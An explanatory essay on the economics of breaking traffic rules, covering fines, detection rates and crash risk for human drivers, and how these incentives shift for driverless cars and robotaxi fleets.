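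Red lights don't lend themselves to a formula like this, so Bar-Ilan's crash rates for San Francisco and Fairfax remain the most usable figures.

### The driver's loss and everyone else's

Part of this added risk falls on other people, and a purely self-interested driver ignores that part. Jondrow, Bowes and Levy (1983), in *The Optimum Speed Limit*, worked out how much difference this makes. In their model, the best speed for a driver is

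√( value of time / (value of life × added risk of death + petrol price × added fuel) )

where the added risk and the added fuel are per mile, for each extra mph. To find the best speed for society, they add the harm to others to the bottom of the fraction, which lowers the result.

They assumed that drivers choose 85 mph when there is no limit, which was roughly the speed on the German autobahn at the time. They valued time at $15 an hour and assumed that driving faster adds half as much risk of death for others as for the people in the driver's own car. Under these assumptions, the best speed for society is 75.5 mph. It rises to 78.5 mph if the added risk to others is only a quarter of the added risk to people in the car, and falls to 72.9 mph if it is three-quarters.

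Harm to other road users accounts for about 7 mph of the 9.5 mph gap between 85 and 75.5 mph. The rest arises because faster driving raises the price of oil, and Jondrow and colleagues counted the extra money paid to foreign producers as a loss to Americans.

They inferred the value of a life from the speed drivers choose, instead of assuming one. Someone who settles on 85 mph when time is worth $15 an hour must value their own life at about $1.7 million. But this works only if drivers know the risks and how much time they save. If drivers underestimate the danger or overestimate the time saved, they value their lives more than their speed suggests, and the best speed for everyone is lower than 75.5 mph.

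The harm to others also rises quickly with speed. Jorgensen and Wentzel-Larsen estimate that when a driver who is already faster than average speeds up by 1%, the accident costs they impose on other drivers rise by about 4%.

### How often do speeders get caught?

Roadside cameras may be less of a threat than they look. Norway had 159 speed-camera boxes in 1996, but Jorgensen and Wentzel-Larsen calculate that they were switched on only 4.7% of the time, so a driver who sped past one had about a 1 in 21 chance of a penalty. The boxes still seem to have deterred speeding. Signs warned drivers that they were entering a camera zone, and only 0.3% of those checked there were speeding, compared with 4% at police radar and laser checks elsewhere.

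According to the Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2026), police in England and Wales, excluding London, recorded 2,536,194 speeding offences in 2024, the most since comparable records began in 2011. Cameras detected 98% of them. Motor vehicles covered 286.4 billion miles in the same area, so police recorded one offence for every 113,000 miles (182,000 km). This is almost three times the Danish motorway rate used for Fosgerau's threshold, but someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would still be caught only about once in 11 years.

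As in Denmark, the risk per mile of speeding is higher than this average. *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* reports that in free-flowing traffic in 2024, 44% of cars exceeded the limit on motorways, 43% on 30 mph roads and 9% on single carriageways with the national limit. If a third of all miles were driven above the limit, there would be one recorded offence for every 38,000 miles of speeding.

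Many drivers who are caught don't pay a fine. In about half of the motoring offences that the Home Office counts, most of which are speeding, the driver took a retraining course instead. Another 37% ended in a fixed penalty and 12% in court action. A driver can take a course for the same offence only once in three years. Under the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Speed enforcement and disposal guidance*, police can also give advice or take no action.

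The standard fixed penalty for speeding is £100 and three points, according to GB News' *Millions of motorists risk £100 fine and driving ban this year*. At one offence per 38,000 miles of speeding, the expected fine is about a quarter of a penny per mile. Driving at 80 mph instead of 70 saves 6.4 seconds per mile, worth 1.8 pence to someone who values time at £10 an hour. The fine alone is therefore a weak deterrent, though the points may matter more to a driver who already has several.

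### One trip, counted twice

On 50 miles of empty rural motorway in Washington State in 2008, a driver would save 5 minutes and 21 seconds by driving at 80 mph instead of the 70 mph limit. If the driver were late and valued time at $30 an hour, well above Wolff's average, the saving would be worth $2.68.

Wolff's fuel figures imply that the faster trip burns an extra 0.3 gallons, which costs 90 cents at $3 a gallon. He also estimates that tickets cost the average driver 11.5 cents per hour of driving. He assumes police ignore anyone below 75 mph, so the faster drivers pay all of this cost. If a quarter of drivers go faster than 75, they pay about 46 cents an hour, or 29 cents for this trip.

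Jondrow and colleagues' figures imply 0.67 extra crash deaths per billion miles for each extra mph. Over this trip, that adds about a one in three million chance of a death. If preventing a death is worth $6 million, a round figure chosen for illustration, the added risk costs $2.02. The people in the car bear two-thirds of that risk.

| | Driver's side | Everyone's side |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | +$2.68 | +$2.68 |
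| Extra fuel | −$0.90 | −$0.90 |
| Expected fine | −$0.29 | $0 |
| Risk to people in the car | −$1.35 | −$1.35 |
| Risk to others | $0 | −$0.67 |
| Net result | +$0.14 | −$0.24 |

Speeding is barely worthwhile for the driver, but not for society. The fine counts as zero for society because it only moves money from the driver to the state. The table leaves out moral cost, and 15 cents of it would be enough to keep this driver at 70. It also leaves out injuries and damage to cars, which would make speeding worse for both the driver and society.

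However, the answer changes only for drivers who value their time at between about $28 and $33 an hour. Speeding is a mistake on both counts below that range and worthwhile on both above it. The range is narrow partly because the expected fine already charges the driver for over 40% of the risk to others. The range would probably be wider on a city street, where pedestrians bear more of the danger.

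An average driver, with time worth $12 an hour, saves only $1.07 worth of time by speeding and should stay at 70. But if this driver overestimates the saving fourfold, as people did in the survey by Fuller and colleagues, it seems worth about $4.30. Speeding then seems worthwhile even to someone who correctly counts the fuel, the fine and the danger to themselves.

The crash figure is the weakest input. It comes from American data from the 1970s and assumes that risk rises linearly with speed. Ellison and Greaves estimate that speeding on Sydney's 100 km/h roads causes one death for every 18,947 hours it saves. At that rate, this trip would be 14 times as deadly, and the risk to the people in the car alone would cost over $200 for every hour saved. Hardly any driver should then speed, whether or not they count other people's losses. The Sydney figure probably includes more dangerous roads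 than an empty motorway, and drivers who go far above the limit, so it may exaggerate the risk of this trip.

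## Do human drivers behave as the model predicts?

The model predicts that fewer drivers will break a rule if the fine or the chance of detection goes up, and that more will if their time becomes more valuable. Governments have tested the first prediction many times by raising fines and installing cameras, and drivers have mostly responded as predicted. But the responses are often small, and some of the results need explaining.

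### Red-light fines and cameras

In 1996, Israel raised its fine for running a red light from 400 to 1,000 shekels (about $122 to $305). *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) uses data on a random 1% of Israeli drivers (21,677 people) from 1992 to 1999. The average driver got 0.073 red-light tickets in the three and a half years before the increase was announced and 0.050 in the three and a half years after. Tickets fell 32% after the fine rose 150%, which gives an elasticity of about −0.21. At that elasticity, a 10% higher fine would reduce violations by about 2%.

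Young drivers responded most to the higher fine, with an elasticity of −0.36 for those aged 17 to 30 and −0.16 for older drivers. People with older cars responded more than people with new ones, which fits the model if owners of older cars are poorer, because the same fine hurts poorer people more. Drivers with criminal records ran more red lights than others but cut back at least as much. The elasticity was −0.23 for Jewish drivers and only −0.10 for non-Jewish drivers, who may have known less about the increase or been less inclined to pay their tickets.

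Every Israeli driver faced the new fine, so there was no comparison group, and other changes over those years may explain part of the fall. But California raised its fine from $104 to $271 in January 1998, and violations fell there too. The elasticity was −0.26 in San Francisco and −0.56 in Oxnard, though the cameras Oxnard had installed less than a year earlier may have inflated its figure.

An elasticity of −0.2 may look low because the fine is only part of what a violation costs the driver. In the worked example of the red light, the expected fine was 55 cents out of a total cost of $2.75, so a 10% higher fine would raise the total by only 2%. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote do a similar calculation that includes insurance. A ticket raised the average Californian's premiums by about $160 a year for three years, so the full cost of a ticket rose by 30% when the fine rose by 161%. Measured against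 the full cost, the San Francisco elasticity is −0.94. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote still prefer the smaller figure, partly because some drivers could avoid the higher premiums by going to driving school.

Drivers also respond to the chance of being caught. Researchers filmed junctions in Fairfax, Virginia, before the city announced its red-light cameras and again a year later. Violations at the camera junctions fell by 50% relative to junctions in nearby cities without cameras. The estimated chance of a ticket rose from 1.1% to 3.6%, so the elasticity of violations with respect to that chance was −0.22, almost the same as for the Israeli fine. Risk-neutral drivers would respond equally to proportional changes in the fine and in the chance of a ticket, but the estimates are too rough to rule out risk-seeking or risk aversion.

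Crashes don't necessarily fall as much as violations. A fine may stop a driver who runs a red light when nothing is coming, but not a reckless one. In San Francisco, enforcement reduced violations by 42% but red-light crashes by only 10%, according to the city. Oxnard had 32% fewer collisions in which the front of one car hit the side of another.

### When higher fines make little difference

Studies from other places are less consistent. *Association between increase in fixed penalties and road safety outcomes* (2016) combines nine studies of compliance and finds that violations fell after fine increases of up to about 100%, but not after larger ones. Goldenbeld, in *Increasing traffic fines*, gives a breakdown by size:

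| Increase in the fine | Change in violations |
|---|---|
| Up to 50% | None |
| 50% to 100% | 15% fewer |
| Over 100% | 4% more |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the model or with the results from Israel and California, where fines more than doubled and violations fell. The rows share only nine studies, most of which did not control well for other changes at the time. That is too little good evidence to conclude that doubling a fine is safe and tripling it is counterproductive. Goldenbeld adds that higher fines do not seem to influence the most serious and frequent offenders.

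*Increased penalties make people use the seat belt* (Elvik, 2004) examines the effects of Norway's increases in traffic fines between 1995 and 2003. At ordinary traffic-counting stations, more drivers broke the speed limit over time and the higher fines had no effect, but at speed cameras, higher fines tended to go with fewer violations. Elvik attributes the difference to the risk of being caught.

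The model predicts this, because a higher fine adds little to the expected fine where detection is rare. On the Danish motorways Fosgerau studied, the expected fine was almost 60 times too small to offset the time saved by speeding, so doubling it would have made hardly any difference. The same increase matters far more to a driver approaching a camera.

Finland also raised its fixed fines for minor speeding. The University of Helsinki's *Speeding decreased after fixed fines were increased* compares the 12 months before the increase with the first year after it. The researchers concluded that the higher fines had curbed speeding slightly, but speeding had already been declining.

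### Do drivers know what the fine is?

Finland's income-based fines provide a more demanding test, because the penalty jumps at a particular speed. Up to 20 km/h over the limit, every driver pays a fixed fine of at most €200. Above that, the police set a number of units according to the speed, usually 10 to 12 just past the threshold, and multiply it by an amount that depends on income. For a driver without dependants, each unit costs

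(monthly net income − €255) / 60

A driver with a net income of €4,062 a month, the average for the top quarter, pays about €63 per unit. One extra km/h therefore raises this driver's fine from €200 to at least about €635.

Such a driver has a good reason to stay just below the threshold, but Kaila found no clustering there even among the top quarter of earners. Perhaps drivers don't know the rules, or perhaps they don't think it worth working out the exact threshold, since speedometers are inaccurate and the police deduct 3 km/h or 3% from the measured speed.

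Kaila separates these explanations by looking at what drivers do after a fine. A driver who already knew the rules would learn nothing from the fine and should carry on as before. But drivers caught just above the threshold, who paid about €200 more on average than those just below it, were 15% less likely to commit another traffic offence in the next six months. Reoffending fell by 4.5 percentage points in the top quarter of earners, whose fines jumped by about €500, and hardly changed in the bottom quarter, whose fines jumped by about €50. After a year, the overall effect was no longer statistically significant.

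These drivers responded to fines they had received, even though the threat of the same fines had not slowed them down. Kaila suggests that people imagine the fine rising steadily with speed, and that an unexpectedly large one makes them think it rises more steeply than they had assumed. They still weigh costs against benefits, but they misjudge the fine. Traxler and colleagues found some clustering in Germany, perhaps because the steps there are the same for everyone and therefore easier to learn.

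### Do richer people drive faster?

If time is worth more to people with higher incomes, they should drive faster. In the simplest version of Fosgerau's model, the cost of driving a kilometre is lowest at

V = √(w / (p × F))

Doubling the wage w should therefore increase the speed V by 41%, an elasticity of 0.5.

Fosgerau tested this on 58,385 Danish car trips from 1996 to 2001, calculating average speeds from the times and distances that drivers reported in telephone interviews. He controlled for distance, age, sex, family and how built-up the route was. The elasticity of speed with respect to income was about 0.02, so someone with twice the income drove only about 1.5% faster. The effect was stronger on long trips. Drivers at the 90th percentile of income went 0.2 km/h faster than those at the 10th on a 2-kilometre trip, and 4.5 km/h faster on a 200-kilometre one.

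So the prediction has the right sign but is about 25 times too large. Part of the reason is that drivers can't go faster in a traffic jam or at a red light, however high their income. The survey also recorded neither the route nor the speed limit, and Fosgerau thinks the effect would look larger with that information. Another likely reason is that this version of the model leaves out the crash loss. Richer people would probably pay more both to save time and to avoid injury. If both amounts double, the driver has little reason to change speed.

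### Why do most people stop at red lights?

Before Fairfax installed its cameras, about 99% of red-light violations went unpunished. Yet Bar-Ilan estimates that only 2.5% of drivers who had the opportunity to run a red light there did so, and the figure was 0.6% in Israel before the fine increase. These low rates need explaining if detection is so rare.

The fine alone should be enough to stop most drivers from running the light, provided they have a rough idea of the odds of being fined. The expected fine is 55 cents, so a driver who would save one minute would have to value time at more than $33 an hour to come out ahead, even if there were no danger. Most drivers value their time at less than that.

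The danger of a crash should stop nearly everyone else. In Israel, a driver who ran a red light had a 1 in 1,280 chance of a crash with slight injuries and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal one. To save a minute, a risk-neutral driver would accept the first risk only if a slight injury were less bad than losing 1,280 minutes, or about 0.9 days, and the second only if death were less bad than losing 69 days. These figures don't explain why 1% or 2% of drivers still go.

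This small group matters for Becker's argument that a severe but rare penalty can deter as well as a mild but frequent one, because a fatal crash is about as severe as a penalty can be. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, prove that the argument also holds under the two leading alternatives to expected utility, rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory. In both theories, people typically overweight small probabilities, which should make a rare disaster a stronger deterrent.

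al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010), in *Probability Weighting Functions*, conclude that some drivers simply ignore very small risks, or nearly do. They offer seat belts as another example. Before 1985, only 10% to 20% of American motorists wore one voluntarily, although evidence that belts save lives was public. The explanation is plausible, but it isn't needed for drivers who run a light only when the danger is far below average.

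Fast drivers mention safety more than fines. Corbett, Simon and O'Connell (1998) interviewed 112 faster-than-average British drivers for *The deterrence of high speed driving* and showed them photographs of an urban road and a motorway. Most said safety and control would limit their speed, and some mentioned the risk of being caught. When the interviewers removed that risk, nearly all named safety and control. Typical penalties would have had little effect on how often they drove at 40 mph in a 30 mph area, unless they were very likely to be caught within the next month.

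But these drivers judged their own safety poorly. Most thought their accident risk didn't rise as long as they felt comfortable and in control, even well above the speed limit. They were more willing to accept that speed causes accidents in general than that their own speed might cause one. Fear of a crash does restrain them, but they underestimate the risk.

Moral cost also seems to affect how people drive. Corbett and colleagues interviewed traffic police, magistrates and driving instructors. Nearly all said their job made them drive more slowly off duty, although most admitted to speeding at least occasionally. Some of this effect may come from fear of embarrassment, which would count as part of the penalty.

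Traffic speeds in Finland suggest the same thing. The police there issue no ticket until a car is 7 km/h over the limit, so a driver who cared only about fines would have no reason to slow down before that. Yet Kaila's data show that speeds peak around the limit. Some drivers may not know about the tolerance, but others probably keep to the limit because it is the limit.

American city drivers often do too. Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, analysed 20-second recordings of traffic in six cities, leaving out cars that were moving at less than 80% of the limit. The remaining cars kept strictly to the limit more than 60% of the time and rarely exceeded it by more than a third. (Bogdoll and colleagues give this last figure as 25%, but they divide the limit by the speed, and a ratio of 0.75 means a speed 33% above the limit.)

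### A fine that made parents later

A fine can also increase the behaviour it penalises. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) reports an experiment at 11 day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, seven randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. They removed the fine after week 16. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the counts for each centre.

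| Weeks | Seven centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| 5–16, fine in force | 14.9 | 9.2 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 16.8 | 8.3 |

Lateness nearly doubled in the centres that introduced the fine and stayed high after they removed it. Gneezy and Rustichini argue that the fine changed how parents understood the situation. The contract gave the closing time but not the consequences of missing it, so parents had to guess. Once the fine was introduced, they knew that being late would cost them 10 shekels, when a babysitter would have charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

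In terms of the model, the fine probably reduced the moral cost of being late by more than 10 shekels. A parent who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now think of the extra time as something they were paying for, and removing the fine didn't bring the guilt back. Jorgensen and Wentzel-Larsen suggest the opposite effect for speeding, where a heavier penalty may increase the moral cost.

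Both effects are possible, and which one dominates probably depends on the size of the fine and on what people believed before. Gneezy and Rustichini suspect that a very large fine would have ended the lateness, and they don't claim that fines generally backfire. Drivers already know that running a red light is illegal and carries a fine, which in Israel was 100 times the day-care fine, so raising that fine doesn't turn a favour into a purchase in the same way. The experiment is more relevant to small fines for minor violations, which drivers can easily come to see as fees.

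### What drivers believe about detection

Drivers can respond only to the detection they expect. In Fairfax, violations at junctions without cameras also fell by 34% relative to the other cities. Fairfax had advertised the programme and put up signs at the city limits but not at the junctions, so drivers didn't know which junctions had cameras. In Oxnard, violations fell more at junctions without cameras (49%) than at those with them (39%). In Israel, by contrast, violations at a camera junction fell by about 2% for each month after the camera was installed, probably because regular drivers learned where it was.

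This doesn't contradict the model, which can use the perceived chance of detection. But it makes the model harder to test, because almost any behaviour is rational given some belief about the odds. So we need to know whether beliefs change with actual enforcement. In 1991, five two-officer patrols spent six weeks trying to reduce speeding on 40 kilometres of Norwegian road. *Increased police surveillance* (Vaa and Christensen, 1992) found a clear rise in drivers' perceived risk of being caught.

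Fosgerau thinks drivers can also estimate their chance of being caught without seeing any police. In his view, they can infer from other drivers' speed that those drivers think detection is unlikely, and combine this with their own history of tickets. This seems optimistic, because an English driver who gets a ticket about once in 11 years has little experience to learn from, and other drivers may be just as badly informed. Visible or well-publicised enforcement should therefore change behaviour more than the same amount of unnoticed enforcement.

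### When the police respond to drivers

So far, we have treated the chance of detection as something the driver can't affect, like the chance of rain. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, calls this the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". The police may patrol more if drivers speed more. The driver and the police are then playing a game, in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does.

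Suppose that speeding is worth 2 to the driver and the fine is 10. A patrol costs the police 1, and speeding that goes unpunished costs them 4. (These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.)

| | Police patrol | Police stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Driver speeds | Driver −8, police −1 | Driver +2, police −4 |
| Driver obeys | Driver 0, police −1 | Driver 0, police 0 |

No box in the table is stable. If the police patrol, the driver should obey. If the driver obeys, the police should stay away to save the cost of the patrol. If they stay away, the driver should speed, and then the police should patrol again.

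The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both sides choose at random with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent. The driver is indifferent if the police patrol 20% of the time, because the expected fine of 0.2 × 10 then equals the gain of 2. The police are indifferent if the driver speeds 25% of the time, because unpunished speeding then costs them 0.25 × 4 = 1 on average, the same as a patrol. In general,

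chance of a patrol = gain from speeding / fine

chance of speeding = cost of a patrol / cost of unpunished speeding

The fine appears only in the first equation. If the government doubles it to 20 and the police still patrol 20% of the time, speeding loses the driver 2 on average, so the driver stops speeding. Patrols then waste money, so the police cut them back. In the new equilibrium, the police patrol 10% of the time, so the expected fine is still 2, and the driver still speeds 25% of the time. To reduce speeding, the government would have to make patrols cheaper or give the police more reason to care about unpunished speeding.

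Torkel Bjørnskau and Rune Elvik published a game model of traffic enforcement in 1992. In *A comparative analysis of accident modification functions for traffic law enforcement*, Elvik argues that the model can help to interpret studies of how enforcement affects accidents.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The police have to notice how much people speed and adjust their patrols in response, and drivers have to notice the adjustment. The police also can't benefit from the fines. If they kept the money, a higher fine would make patrols more worthwhile, and speeding would fall. Finally, the police need enough officers to reach the equilibrium. In the example, if they can patrol only 5% of the time, a fine of 10 deters nobody, but a fine above 40 would deter drivers from speeding.

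Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) debated whether a one-off game between two players is enough to represent crime and punishment. Bianco argued for a repeated game, which better fits drivers and police who use the same roads every day.

Danish police don't seem to have behaved as the game assumes. Average motorway speeds rose from 103 to 114 km/h between 1986 and 1998, but the number of fines generally fell, despite a political decision in 1992 to increase enforcement. A fixed camera, unlike a patrol, stays in place when drivers start to obey the limit. Higher fines should therefore still deter speeding at cameras, even if Tsebelis is right about patrols. The Norwegian results fit this.

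Most studies of higher fines can't rule out his prediction for patrols. Goldenbeld notes that they measured violations soon after the increase, and the police may not have had time to respond by then. The Israeli study is more informative about cameras, because Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote followed drivers for three and a half years after the announcement. The police kept 34 to 40 red-light cameras running each month from 1995 to September 1998, so enforcement stayed fairly steady while the fine rose, and drivers ran fewer red lights.

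## What happens to each factor when nobody is driving?

A human driver who breaks a rule saves time, risks a fine and a crash, and may feel guilty. With a driverless car, these consequences fall on different people, and the engineers who made the decision may not be among them. The table compares a human driver, a privately owned driverless car, and a fleet of robotaxis (driverless cars that carry paying passengers).

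| | Human driver | Private driverless car | Robotaxi fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The driver, on the road | The maker, perhaps with settings for the owner | The operator and the maker |
| Time saved | Driver and passengers | Passengers | Passengers, and the operator if it can fit in more trips |
| Fine | Driver | Owner, maker or nobody | Operator, maker or nobody |
| Detection | Police and cameras | Also the car's own records | Also the car's own records, regulators and a watchful public |
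| Crash | Driver's own body and liability | Passengers' bodies, and whoever is liable | Passengers' bodies, and whoever is liable |
| Moral cost | Driver's discomfort | Only what designers build in | Only what designers build in |
| Licence points | Driver can lose the licence | No direct counterpart | The nearest thing is the fleet's permit |

### Time, fines and points

Saving time is probably worth less in a driverless car, because a passenger who can sleep or answer emails loses less from a slow journey than a driver does. If this halved the value of time in the red-light example, running the light would save 50 cents' worth of time instead of a dollar's. When the car is empty, the time matters only if somebody is waiting for the car.

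A robotaxi operator gains from a faster trip only if the car can carry someone else in the time saved. The operator also has no driver to pay, so it loses only fares when a car is stuck behind a delivery truck, while an ordinary taxi company would also be paying wages. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, in *When Engineering Meets Economics*, cite an estimate that removing the driver saves $1.80 a mile, and they expect robotaxi fleets to arrive before private driverless cars.

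The passenger who was in a hurry usually doesn't pay the traffic fine, and whether the operator does depends on local law. Companies can afford much larger fines than most drivers. Waymo paid $957,008 for parking tickets in San Francisco over about 18 months, according to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). Polinsky and Shavell cap fines at the offender's wealth, which is a much looser limit for a large operator. But a £100 fine designed for a person will hardly be noticeable in its accounts.

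Licence points are harder to replace, and they may deter drivers more than fines do. In July 2022, Queensland raised all its speeding fines but raised the points only for driving 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, from one to three. Drivers there can lose their licence for collecting 12 points in three years. Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, compared drivers whom fixed cameras caught shortly before and after the change. Reoffending fell by 4.6 percentage points (13%) where both fines and points rose, with no comparable effect where only fines rose. But the fine for 11 or 12 km/h over also rose by the largest percentage, from A$183 to A$431, so the points may not explain the whole difference.

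Points wouldn't work well for a fleet. At the British rate of three points per offence, a fleet with 1,000 fines would have 3,000 points, so if it counted as a single driver, it would be banned almost immediately. Treating each car as a driver would achieve very little, because the operator could replace a banned car with another one running the same software. Human drivers in Queensland seem to have avoided points in a similar way. When the points went up, more car owners named someone else as the driver in cases where the camera might not have shown who was driving.

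### Who sees the violation?

A driverless car's sensors record much of what it does. Sartor and colleagues suggest the car should also log its legal reasoning, so that investigators can find out why it broke a rule. But the company usually has these records first, and they don't lead to a penalty unless a regulator, a court or the police obtain them.

Robotaxis are also easy to recognise, and people film them. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that cameras caught two Waymos in San Francisco on the same day. One tried to get round highway-patrol cars, and the other was driving with a parking ticket on its windscreen, which would be unlikely to make the news if a human were driving.

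When a human driver rolls through a stop sign, we learn almost nothing about other drivers, but when a driverless car does it, every car with the same software may do the same in similar conditions. One video of a driverless car can therefore lead a regulator to thousands of other violations.

On the other hand, a fleet could avoid detection better than any individual driver. Drivers in Israel took months to learn which junctions had cameras, whereas an operator could send the locations to every car overnight. Its cars could then break rules only where there was no camera. This would reduce the number of fines, but the software would be very damaging evidence if investigators examined it.

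### The crash and the conscience

The biggest change is that the people who decide how the car drives no longer risk being hurt. In the red-light example, fear of a crash was enough to stop the driver even without enforcement. On the 50-mile motorway trip in Washington State, speeding gained the driver only 14 cents after subtracting $1.35 for the risk to people in the car. Someone who left out that risk would see a gain of $1.49.

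Making somebody pay for crashes doesn't necessarily solve this. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, considers a world where all cars are driverless and every crash involves two of them. Suppose two travellers, A and B, each lose $25,000 in a crash. Without liability, each bears $25,000 of the $50,000 total. If each has to compensate the other, each still ends up $25,000 worse off. If the manufacturers pay instead, they recover the money through a charge per mile, so A and B get their losses back but pay the same amount in charges. In all three cases, travellers face only half the cost of a crash, so they demand too little safety and travel too much. Shavell proposes paying the damages to the state instead of the victims. A and B would then each bear their own $25,000 loss plus $25,000 in damages, which gives them the right incentives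 because each faces the full $50,000.

The finding that ordinary compensation changes nothing depends on both sides suffering similar losses. When a car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian bears nearly all the harm, so making the company pay would change its incentives much more.

The crash risk also depends on how other people respond to driverless cars. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2019) models a manufacturer that sets the car's level of care in production and human drivers who then adjust their own. They may be less careful around driverless cars because they expect the cars to avoid them. If so, a driverless car that occasionally breaks a rule could be more dangerous than a human who does the same, since people nearby would be relying on its caution.

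Software feels no guilt about breaking a rule. The people who instruct it might, but there is evidence that they feel less of it when a machine does the act. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When a machine reported for them, honesty depended on how they instructed it:

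- About 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules.
- About 50% were honest when they chose a data set to train the machine.
- About 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

Car designers have similar options. They can write a rule that allows rolling stops, train a network on human drivers who make them, or reward the software for shorter trips. An engineer who would never write "run the red light" might be comfortable increasing the reward for speed. But the die-roll participants personally earned a few cents by cheating, whereas engineers aren't normally paid per violation and have colleagues who check their work.

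*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* found the opposite effect with driverless cars. People programmed their cars to be more cooperative than they were when driving, because selfish short-term rewards stood out less to them when programming. So delegation may weaken temptation as well as guilt. The profit dial kept the temptation visible, which may explain why the results differ. The study also let owners decide how their cars behaved, but the researchers acknowledged that manufacturers and governments may share that decision in practice, according to Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*.

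Designers can replace guilt with a numerical penalty for speeding in the car's software. Agency theory, which economists use to study how an employer can get an employee with different goals to act in the employer's interest, normally treats the employee's preferences as fixed. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser point out that designers can choose the reward that a car's software learns to maximise. On the Washington trip, 15 cents of moral cost was enough to keep the driver at 70 mph. A designer could set the penalty at the same figure, or so high that the car would never speed just to save time.

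### From a single choice to a policy

An engineer decides for every car at once, so a crash that is very unlikely for one driver can be likely for the fleet. Suppose going round a stopped delivery truck has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious crash. A driver who does this once a week for 50 years has about a 0.3% chance of causing one, while a fleet that does it a million times has a 63% chance of causing at least one.

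Running red lights would be far worse. At Bar-Ilan's rate for San Francisco, a million violations would cause about 200 crashes with injuries. A driverless car might cause fewer by checking the junction more carefully, but its designers would need good evidence before relying on this.

Mistakes spread the same way. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars after some had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). But a correction can also reach every car, while no fine has changed the behavior of every human driver.

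Deciding in advance also removes some excuses. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, discuss a car that will kill several pedestrians unless it swerves and kills one passer-by. They think the law could excuse a human driver who stays on course, because it treats failing to prevent deaths differently from deliberately causing one. They doubt it would excuse a programmer who made the car stay on course, because the programmer would be deliberately choosing the larger number of deaths. Similarly, an engineer who had months to decide what a car should do at a changing light can't blame a bad decision on lack of time, as a driver with only a few seconds could.

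Some policies are not really anyone's decision, though. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes driverless cars' violations mainly to the fact that most models learn to drive implicitly from data. A car might roll through stop signs because the drivers in its training data did. In that case, nobody weighed the time saved against the fine, and the company may discover the policy only through testing or a complaint.

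### A million violations

Suppose a fleet commits a million violations of the same kind in a year, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a £100 fine. A driver who breaks the rule once has an expected fine of 10p, but will actually pay either £100 or, almost always, nothing. The operator will pay about 1,000 fines, or £100,000. If the detections are independent, the standard deviation of the number of fines is

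√(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 32

so in about 19 years out of 20, the bill will be between £94,000 and £106,000. What is a gamble for the driver is a predictable running cost for the operator.

The operator faces the same gamble so often that it ends up paying close to the average, so its attitude to risk is almost irrelevant. Becker's argument that a rare, heavy fine can replace a frequent, light one therefore works better for a fleet than for a driver. A £1,000 fine with a 1-in-10,000 chance would produce the same average bill, though the actual bill would typically vary by about £10,000 either way.

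If each violation saves one passenger one minute, and passengers value their time at £10 an hour, the total saving is worth about £167,000. An operator that could recover all of this through fares would gain about £67,000 after paying the fines.

The detections may not be independent, however, because all the cars follow the same policy. Suppose the chance of a fine is equally likely to be 1 in 2,000 or 3 in 2,000, depending on whether the police start watching for this violation. The average is still 1,000 fines, but the operator will get either about 500 or about 1,500.

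A bigger problem for the operator is its permit, which adds another term to the decision. The operator should allow the violation only if

N × (g − p × F − r × L) > q × K

where N is the number of violations, g is the operator's gain from each one, p is the detection probability and F is the fine. The added crash risk is r, and L is the part of the crash loss that the operator bears. On the right, q is the increase in the chance of losing the permit, and K is what losing it would cost.

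If K is £100 million, a q of 0.1 percentage points costs £100,000 on average, as much as all the fines together. In the example, the operator gains £67,000 after fines, so a q of 0.07 percentage points would make the policy a mistake even without any crashes.

Spread over a million violations, 0.1 percentage points comes to one in a billion per violation, and no company can estimate q that precisely. The risk probably doesn't build up evenly, since a regulator may care more about one injured child than about a million harmless crossings of a solid line. The operator has only one permit to lose in a given place, so it can't rely on averages and might reasonably be more cautious than the formula suggests.

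### Is a company more rational than a driver?

Companies have advantages over drivers in making this calculation. Waymo's cars made over 14 million trips in 2025, according to *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*. With that many trips, a company can measure how often violations are detected, while a single driver, who rarely gets a ticket, has to guess. A company can also calculate the time saved correctly, which most drivers can't, and simulate a manoeuvre thousands of times before allowing it.

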